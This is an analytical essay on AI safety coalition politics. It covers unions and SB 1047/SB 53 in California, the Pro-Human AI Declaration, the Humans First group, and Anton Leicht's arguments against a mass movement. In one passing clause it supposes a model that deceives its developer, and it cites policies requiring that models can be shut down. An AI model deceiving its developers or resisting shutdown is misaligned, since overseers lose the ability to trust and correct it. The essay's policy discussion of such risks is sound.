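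Unions represent only about a tenth of American employees, but they are strong in California and New York, whose legislatures have passed the main state laws on frontier models. Union lobbyists know those legislators well, and union members campaign in elections. Among economic officials, finance ministries can pay for research, and bank supervisors can press banks to reject software that fails a security test.

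Some supporters of this alliance also argue that people could lose control of their future by losing economic power. If so, the unions' main concern is already part of AI safety, and the two sides need not trade favours.

### Work as a source of control

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, criticise safety researchers for studying misuse and rogue AI while neglecting AI's effect on employment. They argue that when AI can do skilled work cheaply, the skill becomes abundant and its price falls. Workers then lose income and bargaining power, while the owners of the systems gain both. They think this loss of "human agency and economic dignity" may be the greatest immediate risk from AI.

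Supporters of these alliances cite *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, to connect wages with human control. People influence institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly because institutions need their labour. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies could ignore most people without suffering for it, so humans could lose control even if no AI system rebelled.

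The risk of human disempowerment is the best reason to treat labour policy as safety policy, but the argument depends on AI replacing most human labour. A society with 8 percent unemployment has a serious problem, but its government still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore worry about job losses over the next five years without accepting the disempowerment argument, and most union members are probably in that position.

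The remedies that Hazra and colleagues propose also do little about disempowerment, the danger they borrow from Kulveit. They recommend better unemployment insurance, retraining, and royalties for people whose work companies use to train models. A displaced translator would be better off with this help but would still have no labour to withhold. Someone who took disempowerment seriously would want permanent public control over the most powerful systems, or limits on which decisions institutions may hand to them. The closest recommendation to this is to give workers a voice in AI policy, so that companies don't write the rules alone.

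Hazra and colleagues disagree with many safety advocates on two other questions. They ask researchers to publish model weights and training data, because they think workers benefit when a few large companies do not dominate the industry. Advocates who worry about biological weapons usually oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, for the same reason they fear theft. Hazra and colleagues also reject slowing AI down, because they think development would move to other countries. Safety advocates could support the paper's proposals on unemployment insurance, but they could not adopt its whole programme without giving up some of their own.

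Hazra and colleagues anticipate the objection that safety research should deal only with catastrophes. They answer that a catastrophe may have slow causes, because inequality and poor education can accumulate until a society becomes unstable. This is plausible, but it would make almost any social problem a safety problem, and it doesn't help readers decide which to tackle first.

### The evidence on jobs

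The paper's evidence for displacement comes largely from freelancers. Job posts for writing and coding on an online labour market fell by 21 percent after the release of ChatGPT, and image-generating tools led to a 17 percent fall in posts for image creation. Freelance work is the easiest kind for a client to stop buying, so these figures are little evidence of what will happen to employees. Hazra and colleagues base their claim that AI mostly helps the best scientists on a study by an MIT student, which MIT disowned in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data. They also describe the standard economic objection that earlier waves of automation created new occupations, but do not answer it.

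The newest employment findings are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. But they titled their update *No Widespread Displacement*, and employers may have cut junior hiring partly for other reasons.

An alliance that promised voters protection from mass unemployment would therefore be taking a risk, because if job losses stayed small, opponents could use the failed forecast to discredit the safety advocates' other warnings. It would be safer to demand better data together. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large employers to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. Economists on both sides of the dispute could use those reports, and so could safety advocates, because a sudden rise in replaced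 jobs would show that AI systems had become more capable outside the laboratory.

### What each partner could support

Unions in service industries mostly deal with AI as something that managers use. Software may set the hours or monitor the work of their members, who include carers, cleaners and shop staff. Whistleblower protection is the frontier AI measure closest to these unions' traditions, since unions have long defended workers who report a danger. They would have no obvious reason to oppose audits of frontier models, but they might not put much effort into supporting them.

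Teachers' unions have to decide how to use AI in classrooms as well as how to restrain it. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union could still support independent tests of products that pupils use, but those companies are now its partners. Performers' unions have a more direct quarrel with developers, who can train a model on an actor's recordings and produce a copy that competes with the actor. These unions want developers to get performers' consent and pay them.

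The building trades stand to gain from the AI boom because electricians, ironworkers and pipefitters build data centres, and a large project can employ them for years. Many other unions and left-wing groups see data centres as a cause of higher electricity bills or as part of the technology that will replace their members. A campaign for a moratorium on data centres would set the building trades against these other unions. A limit on the computing power that companies can use for training might do the same, because it would reduce demand for new data centres. Rules on testing and disclosure avoid this conflict, and ironworkers' unions have supported such rules in California.

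Competition authorities share the advocates' concern about how much power a few developers hold. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. But the commission's usual remedy is more competition, and more competitors would make a race between AI developers harder to slow. If the leading companies agreed to delay their next models until they had better safeguards, a competition lawyer might consider the agreement a cartel. Advocates who want such agreements would need the authorities to promise an exemption.

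Finance ministries and central banks turned to frontier AI because of cybersecurity, as the emergency meeting of American bank executives over Claude Mythos Preview showed. They already had broader concerns about AI. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the main American regulators together under the Treasury secretary, first listed AI as a vulnerability in its 2023 annual report. Bank supervisors also have experience with realistic tests. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, for example, hired specialists attack a bank's live systems using real hackers' methods. These officials could support similar tests for frontier models and a duty to report incidents. But their mandate gives them much less reason to care about a model that deceives its developer without threatening a bank.

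Think tanks that want faster growth are harder to persuade to back regulation, but they may support spending. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises the British Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends offering policymakers who want growth technologies that reduce the danger, such as AI tools that speed up vaccine development and so protect against engineered diseases. She also recommends improving governments' ability to monitor AI, which helps them find useful applications as well as threats. She insists that a proposal must really serve the policymakers' goal and not use it as a disguise. Vaccines meet that condition, but they would do nothing about a model that its developer could no longer control.

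The table sets out the likely terms of a bargain with each partner, judging by its interests and past positions.

| Partner | Safety measures it could support | What it would probably resist |
|---|---|---|
| Service unions | Whistleblower protection, liability, reporting of job losses | Federal law that overrides state rules for workplaces |
| Teachers' unions | Independent audits of products for schools | Rules that cut teachers off from useful tools |
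| Performers' unions | Disclosure of training data, liability for copying | Free release of models trained on their members' work |
| Building trades | Whistleblower protection, security standards for data centres | A moratorium on data centres, caps on computing power |
| Labour economists | Reporting of job losses, access to company data | Limits on AI that lower productivity without clear benefits |
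| Competition authorities | Limits on concentration, audits that small companies can afford | Agreements between rivals to slow down, licences that favour large companies |
| Finance ministries and central banks | Security tests, incident reports, audits of banks' suppliers | Rules that drive investment abroad |
| Growth-minded think tanks | Public money for defensive technology, government monitoring | Licences, broad liability |

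### SB 1047 and its coalition

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious attempt to pass a law on frontier models with the support of such an alliance. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an independent auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack on a power grid.

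Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice, campaigned on the dangers of AI. The third was Economic Security California Action, part of a progressive network best known for promoting guaranteed income. It had proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who could not afford the machines that large companies use. The Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine this proposal with the safety rules.

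The partners kept their own reasons for supporting the bill, which made their alliance an incompletely theorized agreement. When the state Assembly passed it, the safety group's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of critical harm from more powerful models, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke of Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power". The alliance was also a trade, since each side got a clause that mattered mainly to itself.

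SB 1047 had broad labour support. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, lists the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU, the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and broadcasters. More than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, also supported the bill. In September 2024 many of them signed an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom saying that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter* (2024).

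Not all of these supporters believed in the danger the bill addressed. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, wrote that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill because they disliked AI. Astral Codex Ten partly agrees, saying that the union's own letter to Newsom was about copied voices and stolen jobs, and that only the later open letter showed a specific interest in existential risk. NAVA (2024), the voice actors' association, published a letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill to make developers disclose their training data.

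### Opposition, amendments and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. This counts against the suspicion that the largest companies wanted regulation to shut out smaller rivals, although Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill and Anthropic came to favour it after amendments. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as opponents. Opponents also made economic arguments. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House, praised the veto for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

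Wiener made large concessions on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains them from the side of the sponsors:

- Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- They would owe "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, in place of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.
- An existing state agency would take over the main duties of a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.
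- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on modifying an existing model would have no duties under the bill.
- Developers and cloud providers would no longer have to publish uniform prices.

Consumer Watchdog notes that Anthropic had recommended several of the changes, including looser liability. The amendments removed the requirement for uniform prices, which a competition authority might have valued because it would have stopped companies from favouring some customers over others. CalCompute stayed in the bill but moved to the University of California.

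The Assembly then passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Union support probably helped, since unions are influential in the Democratic-controlled legislature, but the record does not show how much of the result was due to unions and how much to public opinion. The sponsors claimed that 77 percent of California voters supported the bill, but a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on found a smaller majority, 62 percent to 25.

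Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

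Astral Codex Ten dismisses this reasoning as insincere, arguing that nobody had opposed the bill for regulating too few models. That is too strong, because business groups did complain that the bill overlooked risky models from small developers, and they repeated the complaint a year later. They may have used the argument mainly to defeat the bill, and CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, listed the veto among its "major policy wins". Astral Codex Ten also suspects that Newsom was returning a favour to technology investors who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021, but its evidence is circumstantial.

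Newsom could also satisfy one of the bill's allies without signing it. In the same month, he signed AB 2013 and two bills that SAG-AFTRA had sought for its members. One of those two makes certain contracts for a digital copy of a performer unenforceable unless the contract describes the intended use or the performer had a lawyer or union representing them. The performers therefore got most of what they had asked for on AI even though the safety advocates lost their bill.

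After the veto, supporters disagreed about whether to broaden the coalition. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast associated with effective altruism, asked whether they should combine SB 1047 with the demands of unions, actors and AI ethics groups in one large bill. Ball urged them not to make an "unholy alliance with the unions". He suggested trying audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately, and feared that AI safety would become one more left-wing cause. Astral Codex Ten replied that supporters had already weakened the bill and the companies had fought it anyway, so Ball would have to show that another compromise could win over any of them.

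### What survived in SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, showed that a weaker law could win over some former opponents. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow many of their recommendations. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, described the approach as "trust-but-verify". Economic Security California Action remained a sponsor, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

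SB 53 requires developers to explain their safety measures but does not prescribe them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every frontier developer must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The table draws on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

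| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | No release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publication of a summary of the developer's own risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Required | No requirement; an earlier draft had one from 2030 |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Reports to the emergency services office |
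| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report violations | Protection for employees who handle safety risks, but not for contractors |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Included | Included, if the legislature provides money |

For a model at SB 1047's $100 million threshold, the first penalty could have reached about $10 million, also the maximum in an earlier draft of SB 53. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily pay $1 million. Losing audits probably matters more, because outsiders now have to rely largely on what developers report about themselves. Excluding contractors makes this worse, since companies often hire outside specialists to test their models.

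The economic partner's main proposal, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, survived in both bills, perhaps because it imposes no duty on any company. The law also gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body that plans CalCompute. That body must recommend ways to strengthen the state's technology workforce and to give existing public employees priority for jobs at CalCompute. But the law offers nothing to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Mass unemployment would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

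Labour support continued for SB 53 but was narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the state labour federation, SEIU California and the ironworkers' council among the bill's supporters, but not SAG-AFTRA or UFCW. Such lists are often incomplete, but SAG-AFTRA's absence would make sense if the performers had wanted protection for their voices and faces and already had it. Anthropic supported the bill from the start of September, arguing that without it competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further.

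Ball's advice to seek a narrower law therefore proved sound, but the unions he had warned against were still in the coalition when SB 53 passed. They did not push the bill to the left, and its text moved steadily towards industry's position. It's harder to tell how much their support achieved. Newsom's experts had recommended much of the bill, and he might have signed it without union support.

The unions' own priority was SB 7, a bill sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions that would have required human oversight when employers use software to discipline or dismiss workers. That priority supports the objection that unions care more about how employers use AI than about how companies develop it. Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, a safety law that gave the federation's members little. The federation could therefore fairly ask safety advocates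 to lobby for its next workplace bill.

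## The case for a broad public coalition of left and right

Unions could help SB 53 in California because Democrats control the state's legislature, but unions have far less influence over Republicans in Congress. Some AI safety advocates therefore want a coalition that also includes churches, parents and President Trump's voters, so that limits on AI have organised supporters whichever party is in power.

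### Why its supporters want both parties

Influence that depends on friendly officials can end with an election. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that made developers report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025, and his administration never enforced Biden's export control on model weights. Experts and officials had worked out most of both policies among themselves, and few voters knew enough about either to object when the administration dropped them.

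Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, argues for a mass movement in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, he says, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. He thinks expert argument alone can never match the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

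An alliance with only one party would be risky for AI safety advocates. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so advocates who had courted only Republicans would have had to start again. Courting only Democrats would still leave them facing a Republican president with a veto. A law also needs defenders after it passes, since a hostile administration can leave it unenforced. If churches and unions both cared about the law, neither party could neglect it without upsetting some of its own supporters.

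Transformer adds that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about AI and extinction. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that condemns violence, so if he is guilty, contact with an organised movement did not prevent the attack.

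### How wide the public concern is

Democrats and Republicans are about equally worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the coalition's statement of principles, is accompanied by more detailed poll results. The institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, and asked them to choose between two descriptions. In the first, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, AI moves fast without heavy rules,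 safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 percent to 10, and those who had voted for Trump in 2024 preferred it by 73 percent to 14.

These margins are too large to be sampling error, but the wording of the question favoured the first answer. That answer combined several popular ideas and mentioned no drawbacks, so a respondent who cared only about children had a reason to choose it. Opponents in a real campaign would talk about China and slower growth. A narrower question was whether to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Of those surveyed, 69 percent agreed and 9 percent disagreed.

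Transformer reports, however, that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation. McCoy concludes that advocates should begin with concerns about jobs, surveillance and children. People feel these now, he said, but "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

### From a statement to an assembly

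In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names some of the signatories:

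- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser
- the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Trump
- Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and five Nobel laureates

Because the text was so short, people could sign it for different reasons. An admiral might worry about weapons that nobody can call back, and a pastor about machines that take a place God gave to humans. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* described Bannon's support as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right, while people with Silicon Valley ties held influential posts in Trump's administration.

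The Future of Life Institute then tried to get agreement on a longer text. On 26 January 2026 about 90 people gathered at a New Orleans hotel for a three-day meeting. They did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a news report republished by the Institute for Family Studies, a signatory. The participants listed by the Future of Life Institute included people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and parents' groups, as well as a dozen of its own staff, among them a faith liaison and a labour organiser.

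Emilia Javorsky, one of the organisers, said theyLeft out industry leaders such as Altman and Elon Musk deliberately, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. This protected the meeting from the suspicion that companies were using the advocates to get favourable rules. It also meant that nobody present could say which rules the companies would accept.

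The institute released the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. It contains 33 principles in five groups. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* gives the number as 34, possibly because the New Orleans draft listed one principle twice. Endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Neither the Heritage Foundation nor the ACLU is listed as an endorser, though both had people in New Orleans. The list of endorsers includes many tiny firms, so its length is a poor measure of political weight.

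The institute had already launched an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", with a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). All five states were due to elect a senator that November.

On 15 September the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" for nearly 300 people in Washington. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) previewed a programme that included Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican; Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and had just left Anthropic over safety fears.

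The main speaker was Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Bannon followed him. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), both attacked the leaders of the AI companies but proposed very different policies. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the 2025 statement, and hoped that Trump and President Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who told the audience "We're not doomers", wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. His plan would be hard to combine with a treaty, which would require American and Chinese experts to agree on what to limit and how to check it.

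The assembly came at a good moment for its organisers, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a slower pace of development days earlier. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. The companies' warnings may have influenced her more than the event did.

### What churches and parents want

Many religious members of the coalition object to AI that replaces people, even if it is safe. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. Transhumanism is the belief that technology should take people beyond their natural limits. The Declaration responds to such concerns by opposing legal personhood for AI and defending families and faith communities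 against artificial substitutes.

Religious groups and AI researchers can support the same ban on superintelligence, but they may disagree about when to lift it. Proof that people could control such a system would satisfy many researchers, but religious supporters who think that machines should not take over human work and relationships would still have a reason to keep the ban.

Parents' groups are motivated by harm that has already happened. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, endorsed the Declaration and agreed to speak at the assembly. She wants Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-debated bill on social media, because "we don't trade lives". She would probably oppose a weak AI bill in public even if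 negotiators added a child-safety clause to win parents over.

The Future of Life Institute now does some child-safety work. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Officials who learn to collect such reports may be better prepared to handle other AI incidents, but they will not learn from the form about a dangerous model that a company is still testing in private.

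### Humans First

Humans First began as an attempt to unite the left and the right in one organisation. Joe Allen, a technology writer for Bannon's *War Room* programme, discussed the idea in the summer of 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. Allen doubted that AI would destroy humanity but thought the researchers' warnings were a good enough basis for a social movement. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organisation in January 2026, and the center lent it money.

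McCoy led its left-wing coalition, and the founders recruited Amy Kremer for the right-wing one. Kremer was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009. She had denied Trump's defeat in the 2020 election and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. This record made her loyalty to Trump hard to question, which was useful to advocates who wanted to reach his voters. Spitfire News describes an early campaign in Florida for DeSantis' proposed AI Bill of Rights.

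In March the two wings met in a New York church hall. A month later Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint arrangement had been a great idea in theory, but left and right used different language and worked in different ways. The left-wing coalition began to form a separate organisation, and McCoy and Allen both left.

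Pressure from other conservatives also seems to have contributed. They called Humans First "astroturf", a campaign that pretends to come from ordinary people, because Open Philanthropy had given more than $10.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which lent Humans First money. Kremer replied that she had taken no money from the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and did not know him. But Humans First had not repaid the loan by the summer, and she would not tell Transformer how large it was. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

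The new identity did not end the accusations. In July, Schmad (2026) reported in the Fox News article *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests. Fox presented this cooperation to conservative readers as something the group had hidden, although it would be an achievement for a broad coalition.

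### Data centres as a source of allies

Those protests were against data centres, an issue that reaches people whom a talk on AI risk probably would not. In The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret*, the political scientist Megan Mullin compares the opposition to protests against low-income housing, but says data centres differ because companies often build them in rural places where people are attached to their communities and already feel ignored. Trump won 69 percent of the rural vote in 2024, so the issue reaches many of his own supporters.

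A summer protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, shows how loose the link to AI safety can be. More than 30 people marched against a site planned by CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. They included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. The protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little more than the name of Humans First, the event's national partner. A local organiser learned only that day that Kremer had helped plan the January 6 rally. Some progressives had already written to her, fearing that the group stood for things they opposed.

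Residents and safety advocates share some aims. Both want the public to have a say in decisions that a few companies now make alone, and a shortage of data centres would slow the training of larger models. But residents can win by persuading a company to build in another county, where it would train the same model. They may also withdraw their objections if the company pays for its own power. In September the House was due to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. The bill would address one of the protesters' main complaints without changing how anyone tests or trains AI.

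Humans First followed the protesters' priorities. It sent a bus on a five-week tour that made more than 35 stops and ended outside the offices of AI companies in San Francisco. The group's 13-point charter focused on residents' rights, unconstitutional surveillance and local control over construction, according to Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* (in Arabic). Kremer also lobbied Congress for AI safety more generally, but a legislator who had seen the tour could reasonably have concluded that her supporters mainly wanted a veto over building permits.

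### How much of the agenda concerns catastrophe

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints will end up dropping existential risk. One way to check is to count the principles in the Declaration, published by the Future of Life Institute, that address catastrophe. In the count below, a principle is "mainly about catastrophe" if it deals directly with loss of human control or an irreversible loss of humanity's options. It "could also help" if it would make a catastrophe less likely while serving other purposes, as liability for defective products would.

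| Group of principles | Total | Mainly about catastrophe | Could also help | Other matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Responsibility of AI companies | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 33 | 7 | 7 | 19 |

Another reader might move two or three principles between columns, but most of the principles would still concern other matters, such as addiction to chatbots, data rights and monopoly. The seven central principles are strong, however, and include the conditional ban on superintelligence, an off-switch, a ban on systems that replicate or improve themselves, and independent review of highly autonomous systems before development starts. AI safety advocates did not have to give up their main demands to get the signatures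 of unions and evangelicals.

Some of their other demands are missing. No principle deals with people using AI to make biological weapons, or with the theft of model weights. The principle called "Pre-Deployment Safety Testing" covers only chatbots and harms such as suicidal thoughts, not dangerous abilities. Legislators could pass a law on chatbots and truthfully claim to have carried out that principle.

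Humans First provides better evidence for Leicht's fear. In October 2026 it published an "America First AI Policy" that combined AI safeguards with export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many safety advocates already support the export controls, but visa restrictions have a weaker connection to safety. Checks on who can handle model weights could prevent espionage, but a general reduction in visas would also keep out foreign safety researchers. Many of the Declaration's progressive signatories would probably oppose it too. Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety had helped to create, was campaigning on immigration less than a year after its incorporation. This looks like agenda drift, although the group's May letter to Trump had asked for mandatory testing, a central demand of the safety agenda.

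The organisers can reply that groups can share principles without sharing a programme. Signatories to the Declaration agree only with "the spirit" of its principles, and the Future of Life Institute put its own name to the preamble. A teachers' union that signed in March is not responsible for what Humans First wrote about visas in October, and Bannon did not endorse a treaty with China by sharing a stage with Sanders.

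This is a good defence of the Declaration, but it also limits what the coalition can offer Congress. A senator cannot tell from the signatures whether unions and evangelicals would both defend a particular bill. When Project Liberty Institute endorsed the Declaration, it warned in a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need further work before they could become policy. Those are two of the subjects on which the companies are likely to fight hardest.

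## The case for narrow coalitions, a deal with industry, or independence

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, predicted trouble like that of Humans First before the group existed. He opposes a mass movement for AI safety and prefers small organisations with separate identities. He has also urged safety advocates to negotiate with the technology investors and executives around President Trump. Other critics of broad alliances would not bargain with other interest groups or with industry. They think advocates should say what they believe and accept whatever support follows.

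### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

Leicht first argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that few people will join a movement because of complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality or the environment. This assumes that catastrophic risk cannot mobilise many people by itself. The survey that ranked existential risk last among concerns about AI supports that assumption.

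He then argues that a movement needs stable demands, because members committed to a demand may see any change to it as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with many different motives behind one demand, but could not transfer that support to another cause. Safety advocates have to revise their demands as the technology changes. Leicht says a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a rule triggered by 10^25 training operations, would be unworkable by 2025.

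This argument assumes that useful safety policies change faster than a movement can. That is truer of technical thresholds than of other demands. The call to prohibit superintelligence contains no threshold, and whistleblower protection doesn't depend on how companies train their models. Even thresholds can last a while. The federal FRONTIER Act of July 2026 uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 did in 2024, though Leicht could reply that legislators are keeping an outdated number.

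AI safety advocates also lack a visible measure of success, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, and can move from seat belts to speed limits while keeping the same goal. Some apparent victories for AI safety might even increase the risk of extinction, for instance if companies stopped releasing their most capable models but kept using them internally.

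In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Leicht applied this point to an AI pause. People who fear for their jobs would mainly want companies to stop deploying AI agents across the economy, while safety advocates want them to stop developing more dangerous systems. A company could satisfy the workers by keeping its agents in-house and still use them to build better models, which is what the safety advocates fear most.

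If all this is right, leaders will struggle to hold members to the original aim, and more popular causes will take over. Politicians could then pass whichever AI law was easiest and claim to have responded to the movement's demands. Humans First's turn to visa restrictions fits this prediction.

Leicht's remaining objection concerns reputation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks public opposition to the ban mattered because senators believed it was spontaneous. If safety funders paid to build a movement, their opponents could dismiss all public concern as manufactured, including concern that would have existed anyway. The reputation of expert groups would suffer too. Leicht accepts that radical protesters often help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as separate, and shared funders would make that separation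 hard to believe.

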